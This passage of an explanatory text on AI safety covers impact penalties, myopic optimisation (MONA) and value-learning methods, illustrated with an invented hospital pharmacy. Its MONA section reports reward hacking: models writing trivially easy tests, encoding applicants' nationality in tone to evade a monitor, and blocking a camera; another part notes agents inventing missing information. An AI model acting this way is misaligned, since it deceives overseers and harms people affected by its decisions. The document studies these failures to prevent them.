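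*r(sₜ, aₜ)* − *β* × *d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is a baseline state to compare it with, and *d* measures the difference. The designer chooses *β*, which sets the size of the penalty for a given difference.

Suppose the system loses 1 point for breaking something. If walking around a vase loses it only 0.1 points in extra time, it walks around the vase. If making an omelette earns 10 points, it still breaks the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, whatever its reward. But the designer has to set *β* about right, because the system does no useful work if *β* is very high and breaks the vase if it is very low.

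The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves from square to square.

| Baseline | What the actual state is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Stopping other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the good it has done |
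| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Causing harm that arrives later, unless the designer corrects for it |

In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. If the agent is penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state, it earns more by taking the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Yudkowsky had warned about an extreme version, in which a low-impact machine freezes the universe to keep it from changing.

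In another example, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it, which earns a reward. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline at every later step. If the penalty is 0.2 per step and the reward is 1, the penalties outweigh the reward after five steps. The agent can score higher by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back so that it breaks.

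Stepwise inaction avoids this because it penalizes the agent for each change only once. However, it misses delayed effects. When the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. To penalize delayed effects, the designer projects two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, with the agent idle in both, and penalizes the difference. This requires a model that can predict both futures well enough.

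There is also the question of how to measure a difference. A simple measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. After any irreversible change the answer is no and the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

*d* = average over all states *x* of max(*R(s′; x)* − *R(s; x)*, 0)

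where *R(s; x)* measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. Imagine a room with three vases, and ignore everything except which of them are broken. There are 2³ = 8 possible states, and all 8 are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one leaves 4, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves 1, and the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which can be quite arbitrary, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

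*d* = average over the extra rewards of |*V(s′)* − *V(s)*|

where *V* is the most the agent could earn from a given state under one of those rewards. If the three extra rewards each pay 1 for keeping one of the vases intact, breaking one vase costs 1/3 and breaking all three costs 1. The method assumes that designers will write the wrong reward at first and correct it later. An agent that has kept its ability to pursue many different goals has often kept its ability to pursue the right one too.

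The two formulas treat gains in the system's power differently. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy system buys all the insulin in the region. Relative reachability penalizes this only slightly, because the system could resell the insulin and so can still reach most states. The attainable-utility measure uses the absolute change in what the system could achieve under many possible goals, so it can penalize the extra power. Neither measure directly counts the harm to patients at the next hospital. Both describe the world by what the system could still bring about, so they can miss a person's loss that the system could have reversed but didn't.

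In tests with a simple learning agent, the measure based on returning to the baseline failed with all three baselines. Agents using it pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, because moving the box anywhere carried the same maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad behaviour when Krakovna and colleagues combined them with stepwise inaction. They called this the bare minimum for an agent to be safe and useful. The grid worlds were small enough for a computer to work out every state, but a hospital has far too many states to do this.

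A more recent paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), addresses how to set the penalty's weight. It still compares each action with a baseline action, but allows any scoring function and adjusts the weight while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that turn a record of past errors into a limit on future ones. The resulting guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so it suits a system whose mistakes are frequent and small, such as a slightly oversized order. The guarantee is much less useful when a single bad outcome could be catastrophic, even if the guaranteed rate is one in 1,000.

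A penalty for side effects can also become a goal with no end. A powerful system might do everything it can to drive its measured impact towards zero. Yudkowsky suggested that it might subtly change people's brains so that they never noticed what it had done. The system would need a stopping point for reducing side effects as well as for the task. It might instead learn which side effects people mind.

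### Looking only a short way ahead

In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind doubts the value of making systems optimise less hard in general. The rationale for doing so is that exploiting a faulty score takes more optimisation than doing the job, so a weaker optimiser would do the job and miss the exploit. Google DeepMind expects this to sacrifice too much capability, because it weakens a system's planning everywhere, even where planning is harmless. It sees more promise in limiting how far ahead training makes a system look.

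Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested that approach. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the expected rewards that follow it:

*r(sᵢ, aᵢ)* + E[Σ *γ*^(*j*−*i*) × *r(sⱼ, aⱼ)*], summed over all later steps *j*

The factor *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

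*r*ᴵ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)* + *r*ᴬ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)*

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. A system trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gets no reward for setting up a trick that benefits it only in a later step.

The target is what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, two or more actions earn the reward together, though each is harmless or useless alone. An overseer who checks actions one at a time can easily miss the hack.

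The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, a language model received a programming problem, wrote tests for the solution, and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, followed by code that passed them but didn't solve the problem. The same model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests that neither model had trained on.

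This was a favourable setting for studying the problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already well trained at programming, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to give it room to improve. They admitted that this probably affected what it learned. Still, each method had ten runs, and although both versions tried the hack during training, only the ordinary one learned to rely on it.

The second test was about hidden reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time, which meant the model could score higher by cheating.

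Models with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. These models had learned to describe the same facts in a different tone depending on the nationality. In one example, a Welsh teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the model's summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that she had very little disposable income, which it could use as a reason to reject her. Changing the nationality greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary models but made no difference to the MONA models, which scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

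In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality, and the researchers think it already tended not to mention it before training began. So the result shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

The third test used a grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 and every step cost 0.01. The episode was meant to end when the camera detected the first box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box, push the other in, then push the first in and earn the reward twice. The extra box increased the total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. In a comment under Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano had relayed a similar story from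 the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose physical robot held a block where it appeared on camera to be in a slot but was really far from it.

Because the grid world was so small, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed one box in and finished, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. When the approval was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which it did good work without blocking the camera. In a real task, developers would have to choose the horizon without having these results to guide them.

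MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with an apparently reasonable check. They let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used its result as the approval. The hack returned, because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary and the fixed decision-maker responded to that tone. The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks good before its outcome is known, which requires understanding the job.

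MONA has other limits, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to each test. A system can do a great deal of harm in one large step, so developers have to keep steps small enough to judge. MONA removes one way that training can produce multi-step tricks, but a model may have learned to pursue them from another part of its training. The method also keeps a model from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognise. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move that AlphaGo played against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant.

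The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because it considered monitoring and fixing individual hacks enough for them. Its language-model tests had only two steps each. They show that the method works where a hack is available and the overseer can judge each step, but not how much it would reduce performance on tasks that take hundreds of steps.

### A goal for the pharmacy

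The invented hospital chose a forecasting program that proposes orders for 400 medicines. "Keep the shelves full" would be a poor goal for it, because a fuller shelf is always a little safer. Asking for a 95% chance that every medicine lasts the week sounds more modest, but with 400 independent medicines each one would need a 99.987% chance. The program would have to pile up cough syrup as carefully as insulin. The hospital could write this instead:

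> Each Monday by noon, propose one order for each medicine, from approved suppliers only. Each order should be the smallest that gives at least a 99.5% chance that stock will last until the next delivery, or 99.9% for the 20 medicines on the critical list. Never propose an order that would bring stock above six weeks' usual use. If the total exceeds the budget, or a medicine can't reach its threshold, report the problem to a pharmacist. Make one pass through the list, take no more than ten minutes, and stop.

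To set the two thresholds, the hospital has to state how many shortages it will accept. With weekly deliveries, about two of the 380 ordinary medicines would run short each week (380 × 0.005 = 1.9), and one of the critical medicines would run short about once a year (20 × 0.001 × 52 ≈ 1). If the staff find two a week too many, they can raise the first threshold and see what the extra stock costs. They would set minimum amounts by hand for medicines with too few past uses to forecast, such as the antidote.

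Asking for "the smallest order" means the program can no longer choose freely among acceptable orders, as the satisficing broomstick could when it flooded the room. The program now has to minimise something, but that is safe here because it only compares numbers of packs and stops at the first number that passes. The same wording would be riskier in an instruction to a system that could search for new ways to obtain medicine.

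A cap on stock serves the same purpose as an impact penalty but doesn't need a baseline, which would be hard to choose in a pharmacy. A penalty measured against Monday's shelves would count every dose a patient takes as damage, and one measured against never ordering would count every useful delivery as a side effect. The cap, however, covers only one kind of harm, and someone at the hospital had to think of hoarding before they could write it. For less predictable mistakes, the pharmacist checks each week the orders that are furthest from normal, using the hospital's past orders as a rough trusted distribution.

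If the hospital retrains the program, it should score each forecast against what the wards asked for before the next delivery. Scoring the program on a whole year's results would reward longer-term schemes. For example, the program might learn to overstock one painkiller so that doctors got used to prescribing it and demand became easier to predict.

Stopping the program should also stop what it has started. Yudkowsky wanted an abort button to switch off any machines an AI had built, as well as the AI itself. Here the program only makes proposals, so a pharmacist can cancel everything by not approving them. After approval, someone has to phone the suppliers to cancel. If the hospital gave the same paragraph to a general-purpose model with a purchasing account, the limits would only be instructions, and the hospital would have to test whether the model followed them.

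## Teaching a system the values its task needs

The invented hospital's written goal for its forecasting program contains numbers that somebody had to choose, such as a 99.5% chance that stock will last until the next delivery. Each number reflects a view about how much waste is worth accepting to avoid a shortage. Staff may act on such a view every week without being able to state it, so a developer could have the program learn it from them instead. This would be narrow value learning, because the program only needs to know what staff want from the stock.

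The table lists five methods, roughly in order of how far the system can outdo its teacher.

| Method | Input | What the system infers | What the designer has to choose | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Situations, and what the teacher did in each | A rule for acting | Which situations to record | Errors that grow once the system leaves familiar situations |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same record, usually with a model of how actions change the world | A reward that explains the actions | How rational to assume the teacher is | Strange plans from a reward that fits the record |
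| Comparisons | People's choices between two results | A score for any result | Which pairs to show, and the form of the score | High scores for results that people reject |
| Norms | Rules, and judgements of whether conduct meets them | A standard for a role | Whose judgements set the standard | Harm to people whom nobody consulted |
| Questions | A request, and the user's answers | What the user meant this time | What a question costs | Silent wrong guesses, or questions nobody reads |

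A system that learns by imitation mostly matches its teacher, but one that can score results can search for better ones than anyone has shown it. This works because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Norms and questions don't extend what a system can achieve much further, but they can supply information that examples and scores leave out.

### Copying a teacher

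In behavioural cloning, a developer records situations and the actions taken in them, then trains a model to assign those actions the highest possible probability. At the pharmacy, each example would pair a Monday stock count with the order a pharmacist placed that day.

A model can match the record closely and still do the job badly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can leave a robot facing a scene that no demonstration covered. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Similarly, an order that is a little too large leaves more stock than the pharmacist ever had on a Monday. She would order nothing, but the program has no example of that. If it places the usual order, the surplus grows.

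*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, this error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Longer demonstrations don't help in those tasks. The proof concerns worst cases. Errors build up less in a pharmacy, because patients keep using up the surplus and a pharmacist can step in.

One remedy is to collect examples from the situations that the system produces. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents one such method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). With DAgger, the program would run for a few weeks while the pharmacist wrote down what she would have ordered given the stock it had left on the shelves, and the developer would add her answers to the training data. Another remedy is to let the system stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies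 an imitator that abstains when conditions have changed, using demonstrations from the old conditions and unlabelled records from the new ones.

Neither remedy corrects the teacher. If the pharmacist over-orders every August because she overlooks the holidays, a perfect copy will over-order every August too.

A model that imitates people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. The gain came from making the model favour its most likely moves. Because different players make different mistakes, the model then tends to choose the move most of them would make over an unusual blunder. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also draw on each expert within that expert's speciality, or combine knowledge from several experts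 that none of them had in full. All three methods depend on the data. For example, a program that copies the most common order among three pharmacists avoids arithmetic slips that only one of them makes, but it repeats the mistake if all three overlook the August holidays.

### Inferring what the teacher was after

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of record to infer the reward that the teacher seems to be pursuing, and the system then plans its own actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument for this approach, that a reward often describes behaviour far more briefly than a full list of what to do in each situation. A reward can also apply to situations that the record doesn't cover. If flu doubles the demand for a medicine, a program that copies past orders has no example to follow, but one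 that has learned how much staff mind shortages can work out a new order from a new forecast.

Inferring a reward also helps when the system can't do everything the teacher does. A pharmacist might cover half of her stock shortages with a standard order and the other half by calling in favours from colleagues at other hospitals. A system that copies her would try to call in favours half the time and do it badly. A system that infers a reward can conclude that the standard order is acceptable, since she often chooses it, and use it every time.

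The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls the problem "famously" underspecified. Consider a vaccine that expires at the end of each week. Let *s* be the cost of each missing dose and *w* the cost of each spoilt one. The best order is then the one that covers demand in this fraction of weeks:

*s* / (*s* + *w*)

Wards use 10 doses in an average week, and the pharmacist orders 14. If she thinks 14 doses will cover 95% of weeks, her order implies that she minds a missing dose 19 times as much as a spoilt one. If she thinks demand is more erratic and 14 doses will cover only 80% of weeks, it implies that she minds a missing dose only 4 times as much. Her order is the same in both cases, so the program can't learn her values from it without knowing her beliefs about demand.

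The designer must also decide how rational to assume she is. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person makes choice *c* with a probability that depends on its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U(c)*])

If *β* is 0, the person chooses at random. As *β* grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's real errors follow patterns, such as misjudging small probabilities, so treating the errors as random noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. Researchers could try to learn a person's biases along with her preferences, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out that she is trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

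Researchers can make the answer unique by adding assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions one recent condition, that some known way of acting has an expected reward of zero in every situation. At the pharmacy, this might mean giving "order nothing" a reward of zero regardless of stock, which is hard to defend when the insulin has run out.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) considered it slow to infer a cost function and then plan with it, so they trained the system to act directly, as if it had done both. They reported that it imitated complex behaviour much better than comparable methods did. A designer who uses this method gets no separate cost function to read and check.

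### Scoring results from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two results is better than to demonstrate a good one. The standard comparison model assigns each result a score *r* and assumes that people usually choose the higher score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with *β* set to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The same formula turned round gives the difference in scores from the share *P* of people who chose A:

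*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

Suppose 20 members of the invented pharmacy's staff answer three questions about an ordinary medicine.

| Question | Result A | Result B | Staff who chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 packs expire | 6 packs expire | 16 of 20 |
| 2 | 10 packs expire | A ward goes without for 1 day | 15 of 20 |
| 3 | 16 packs expire | A ward goes without for 1 day | 6 of 20 |

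The designer decides that the score should fall by *w* for each expired pack and by *s* for each day of shortage:

*r* = −*w* × packs − *s* × days

In the first question, A leads by four packs' worth of waste. In the second, it avoids a day's shortage but wastes ten packs.

4*w* = ln(16/4) = 1.386, so *w* = 0.347

*s* − 10*w* = ln(15/5) = 1.099, so *s* = 4.565

The staff therefore treat a day's shortage as about as bad as 13 expired packs. These weights can be checked against the third question, where result A's lead should be 4.565 − 16 × 0.347, or about −0.98, which gives a 27% chance of choosing A. At that rate, five or six of the 20 people would choose A, and six did. Software would fit all three answers at once, which changes the weights only slightly, to 0.33 and 4.47. If all 20 people had agreed on a question, the logarithm would have been infinite, so developers often add a penalty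 that keeps the weights from growing without limit.

The hospital can also use the fitted values to check the goal it wrote by hand. If a missing pack means a day's shortage and every spare pack expires, then under the vaccine formula a ratio of 13 to 1 justifies covering about 93% of weeks. A target of 99.5% implies a ratio of 199 to 1. Most medicines keep for months, so few spare packs go to waste and a higher target makes sense, but the staff might still want to discuss a gap that large.

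The fitted model is unreliable for results unlike those the staff judged. If a supplier fails, for example, the program might have to compare an insulin order that lets 100 packs expire with one that lets none expire but leaves a ward without insulin for seven days. The orders score −34.7 and −32.0 respectively, so the model predicts that 94% of staff would choose the second, even though a week without insulin could kill patients.

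Nobody had judged a shortage longer than a day or a loss of more than 16 packs, and the questions weren't about insulin. The designer had assumed that a seventh day is no worse than the first. If the score used the square of the number of days, it would fit all three answers equally well, because 1² = 1. The week's shortage would then score about −224, and the program would waste the packs. More answers to the same three questions couldn't show which formula is right. The hospital would have to ask about long shortages and about insulin, or have the program pass such cases to a pharmacist.

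Goodhart's law makes this problem worse, because an optimiser may find its highest scores in options very unlike any people have judged. Staff would notice the failure when they saw orders with excellent scores that they would never have approved.

### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from the instrumental goals that serve them. In the paper's example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The distinction is especially important for narrow value learning, because a system is supposed to learn people's subgoals and has to learn them as subgoals. Comparisons between options can hide whether a goal is terminal or instrumental.

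When people compare two short clips of a system at work, they consider both what happens in each clip and what is likely to happen next. The comparison model developers commonly use counts only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues analysed clips that show a single step from the same starting point. Such clips differ only in where they end, so people judge them by how promising each ending is. With unlimited comparisons linking every situation, the fitted reward equals this promise, which researchers call value, plus a constant. The system has then learned to treat a promising position as a reward in its own right.

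Their main example has three states. The system starts in a common state, worth 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability *ε*. Success takes it to an instrumental state, worth −1, where it can stay or move. Moving takes it to the goal, worth a large amount *M*, and from there it returns to the common state. An extended version of the paper gives the best possible average reward per step:

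*ε* × (*M* − 1) / (1 + 2*ε*)

If *M* is 20 and *ε* is 0.01, the system can earn about 0.19 per step by always moving on. Suppose the learned reward for the instrumental state is 1 instead of −1, which is still only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Always moving on then earns about 0.21 per step in learned reward, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. The system therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

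In this example, any learned reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental state has the same effect. So does a learned reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value. But the result depends on how rarely the system can reach its goal. If *ε* is 1/15, the threshold rises to 1.25, and the same error does no harm. Marklund and colleagues say a task is vulnerable when the system can't revisit the rewarding state often and can stay in, or keep returning to, a promising state that yields little.

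Whether a system gets stuck in an instrumental state also depends on how far it looks ahead. If the learned reward is pure value, a system that considers only its next state will leave the instrumental state for the goal, because the goal has a higher value. A system that adds up learned rewards over a long future gets stuck. The myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues tested avoids that sum, so it can use an overseer's view of what looks promising as a reward.

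The paper proves theorems about its example but includes no experiment with a trained system. Its practical evidence comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high for getting that far. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to a cure. A provider would probably notice and fix that, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

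Marklund and colleagues offer no remedy and leave the question to future work. The closest thing to one is in an earlier paper by two of them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, added the person's expectations to the score of a clip:

score = the rewards in the clip + *V*(final state)

*V* is what the person expects to gain afterwards, even if she is wrong. Fitting *r* and *V* together lets the system separate her goals from her beliefs. The test used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two made different choices. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, and the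 simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expectations then cancelled out.

A pharmacy can apply that last finding with little effort. If staff compared short extracts from the program's log, they might prefer those in which it had flagged low stock, since a flag usually leads to a full shelf. A program that planned ahead could then score higher by letting stocks run low and flagging them again. The three questions avoid most of this problem because they are about the outcomes staff care about in the end, which are expired packs and days without medicine.

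### Following the norms of a role

Comparisons can also measure the wrong person's wishes. A pharmacist might favour one supplier because she gets on with its sales representative, and a system that learned her preferences would favour it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow the norms that people have agreed on for its role.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a single score ranks every pair of results and trades every value against every other, so it can't represent two options that a person can't rank. They accept this limit for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. A pharmacy can similarly trade waste against short delays. But a doctor rationing an antibiotic may have no fixed rate for trading one patient against several others.

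They also argue that developers already teach norms without describing it that way. Companies that train chat systems on human comparisons typically ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who answers is applying a standard, not reporting what she wants for herself. Her comparisons are evidence about that standard, which is what the system is meant to learn. The pharmacy would therefore learn different things from asking "Which order would you prefer?" and "Which order is better stock-keeping for this hospital?", even if it asked the same people and used the same mathematics.

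Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a system with one job to follow standards specific to that job. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and respects other people's interests. A norm of respecting other people's interests could cover the manager who hoards a scarce drug, since a system following it would consider the neighbouring hospital's patients even though none of her own preferences concern them.

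Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered building broad systems in a simpler way, by learning a separate reward for each context and switching between them. If the system still adds up reward across contexts, it has a reason to seek out the contexts that give more. For example, it might persuade users to give it easier instructions. The researchers suggest giving the system no preference between different sequences of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

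The proposal leaves the designer to decide whose judgements define the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and they warn against averaging raters' answers. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, the averaged standard will allow it. Negotiation takes time, and the people with the most to lose may not take part. At the pharmacy, patients and nearby hospitals have a stake in the stock rules, but a developer could easily consult only the pharmacists.

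Norms are also less precise than scores. "Avoid needless waste" doesn't settle whether a program should order 13 packs or 14. A narrow system may therefore need norms to rule out some orders and a score to choose among the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their case for norms as a research agenda. They ran no experiment comparing the two kinds of training, so the advantage of norms is still unproven.

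### Asking the user

A system can also ask what someone means. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) proposed that a system ask only if the expected result after hearing the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, is better than the expected result of acting now.

Suppose the hospital had used a language model that takes typed requests, and a pharmacist asks it for twice as much paracetamol this week. The model is 80% sure she means tablets rather than liquid. The right order is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her a question subtracts 1.

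Act now: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

The system should ask her. If it were 95% sure, acting would be worth 9.5 and the question would waste her time. But suppose she sees every order before it goes out and can correct a wrong one with a loss of 0.5. At 80% certainty, acting is then worth 8 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 9.9, which is better than asking. A hospital that makes mistakes easy to undo can therefore use a system that asks less often.

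To apply the rule, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model list what the user might mean, weigh each possibility, generate possible answers to a question and score what it would do after each. In a test on household tasks, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many. The new assistant also did around 6 points better than one that always asked. However, language models simulated the users, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience.

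Other methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's aim. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a question can reduce this uncertainty without affecting what the system should do. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) partly meets the objection by having the agent ask only when the answer is also expected to improve its use of software tools.

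Today's models tend to ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which ten language models all did this, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. It also describes a test in which agents that lacked information tended to invent it instead of asking for it. If an agent invented a dose or pack size, a pharmacist might not discover it until the delivery arrived. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the more effort they put into reasoning.

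Hospital prescribing software can interrupt staff with too many warnings. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% were clinically insignificant. Staff were usually right to override the alerts, but about four important ones per admission were hidden among the other 44. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

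Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported lower vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. The finding relies on self-reports from a single period, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

Sorting alerts by importance may help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the labels alone don't explain the difference in rates. Even so, the hospital issued about 100 reminders for each prescription they stopped (52,146 reminders for 517 prescriptions).

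A system can replace many low-stakes questions with stated assumptions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written rules of behaviour, reproduces a rule that a model should usually attempt the request and say what it assumed, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. At the invented pharmacy, answering 30 questions a week at two minutes each would double the hour that a pharmacist already spends checking orders. The program could print its guess about a brand of cough syrup on the order sheet, where she can change it, and ask her only about cases such as an insulin shortage longer than any the staff have judged.

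## Whether narrow values are enough for a very capable system

The invented pharmacy's staff treat a day's shortage as about as bad as 13 expired packs. That comparison is enough for a program that only decides how many packs to order. Suppose the hospital replaced the program with a system that could plan better than any person, and asked it to end shortages of an antibiotic. The system might propose buying a share of the factory, campaigning to change patent law, or persuading doctors across the country to prescribe something else. The staff have never considered such plans, so they have taught the system nothing that shows whether they would want them.

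Christiano raised this objection himself in the Arbital essay where he distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. A system that only learns people's present subgoals, and only corrects mistakes they would recognise, seems to rule out such plans.

Ambitious value learning would cover such plans, but it looked very hard to Christiano. The system would have to work out preferences that people express inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and extend them to technologies nobody has invented yet. He doubted that a person always "wants" one particular thing in these cases, and he did not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

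He still expected narrow learning to go much further than it first appears. A system might learn a few goals that are useful for almost any purpose. It might help people think better about what they want. Or it might help only with short-term aims and leave people to form the long-term plans.

### Control and resources

People want some things because they help with nearly everything else. Christiano's examples were staying in control of one's AI systems, gaining resources and influence, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. A system could use all its ingenuity to pursue these without knowing what the resources were for, since people would decide that later. It might thus keep up with a rival system that gathered resources for itself. At the hospital, it could build up savings, supply contracts and good information, and leave the managers to decide whether to campaign about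 patents.

Much depends on what counts as control. A manager who signs whatever the system gives her has only formal control. Christiano accepted that the system would need a robust concept of meaningful control, but thought it could learn one without settling cases where people's intuitions conflict. That seems optimistic, because people's intuitions conflict about persuasion. If a system gives a manager ten accurate arguments for a plan and none against it, people will disagree about whether it has informed her or steered her.

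A critic in a later forum discussion doubted that a system could even judge the worth of resources without knowing their purpose. It could learn a list of things its user finds useful and how useful each one is, but those estimates wouldn't hold in unfamiliar circumstances. To judge what resources are worth in a new situation, it would need at least a rough idea of what people would ultimately do with them.

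Suppose the hospital's past purchases imply that one freezer is worth 1,000 masks, and then a new disease arrives. Masks may become far more valuable if the disease spreads through the air, and freezers may if its vaccine has to stay frozen. The system can't work out how to adjust from the old prices alone. It has to know that the hospital values keeping people alive as an end in itself.

The researcher defending narrow value learning in that discussion accepted much of this. He expected a system to have some idea of people's final aims, though not one precise enough to maximise. It might know, for example, that people don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering. The critic compared this to a human assistant who uses what she knows about her boss's deeper aims without trying to achieve them directly. This answers the objection about prices, but it changes the proposal. The system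 is now safe only if it uses what it knows about final values to interpret its job and doesn't start pursuing those values by itself, whereas before, its safety came from knowing little about them.

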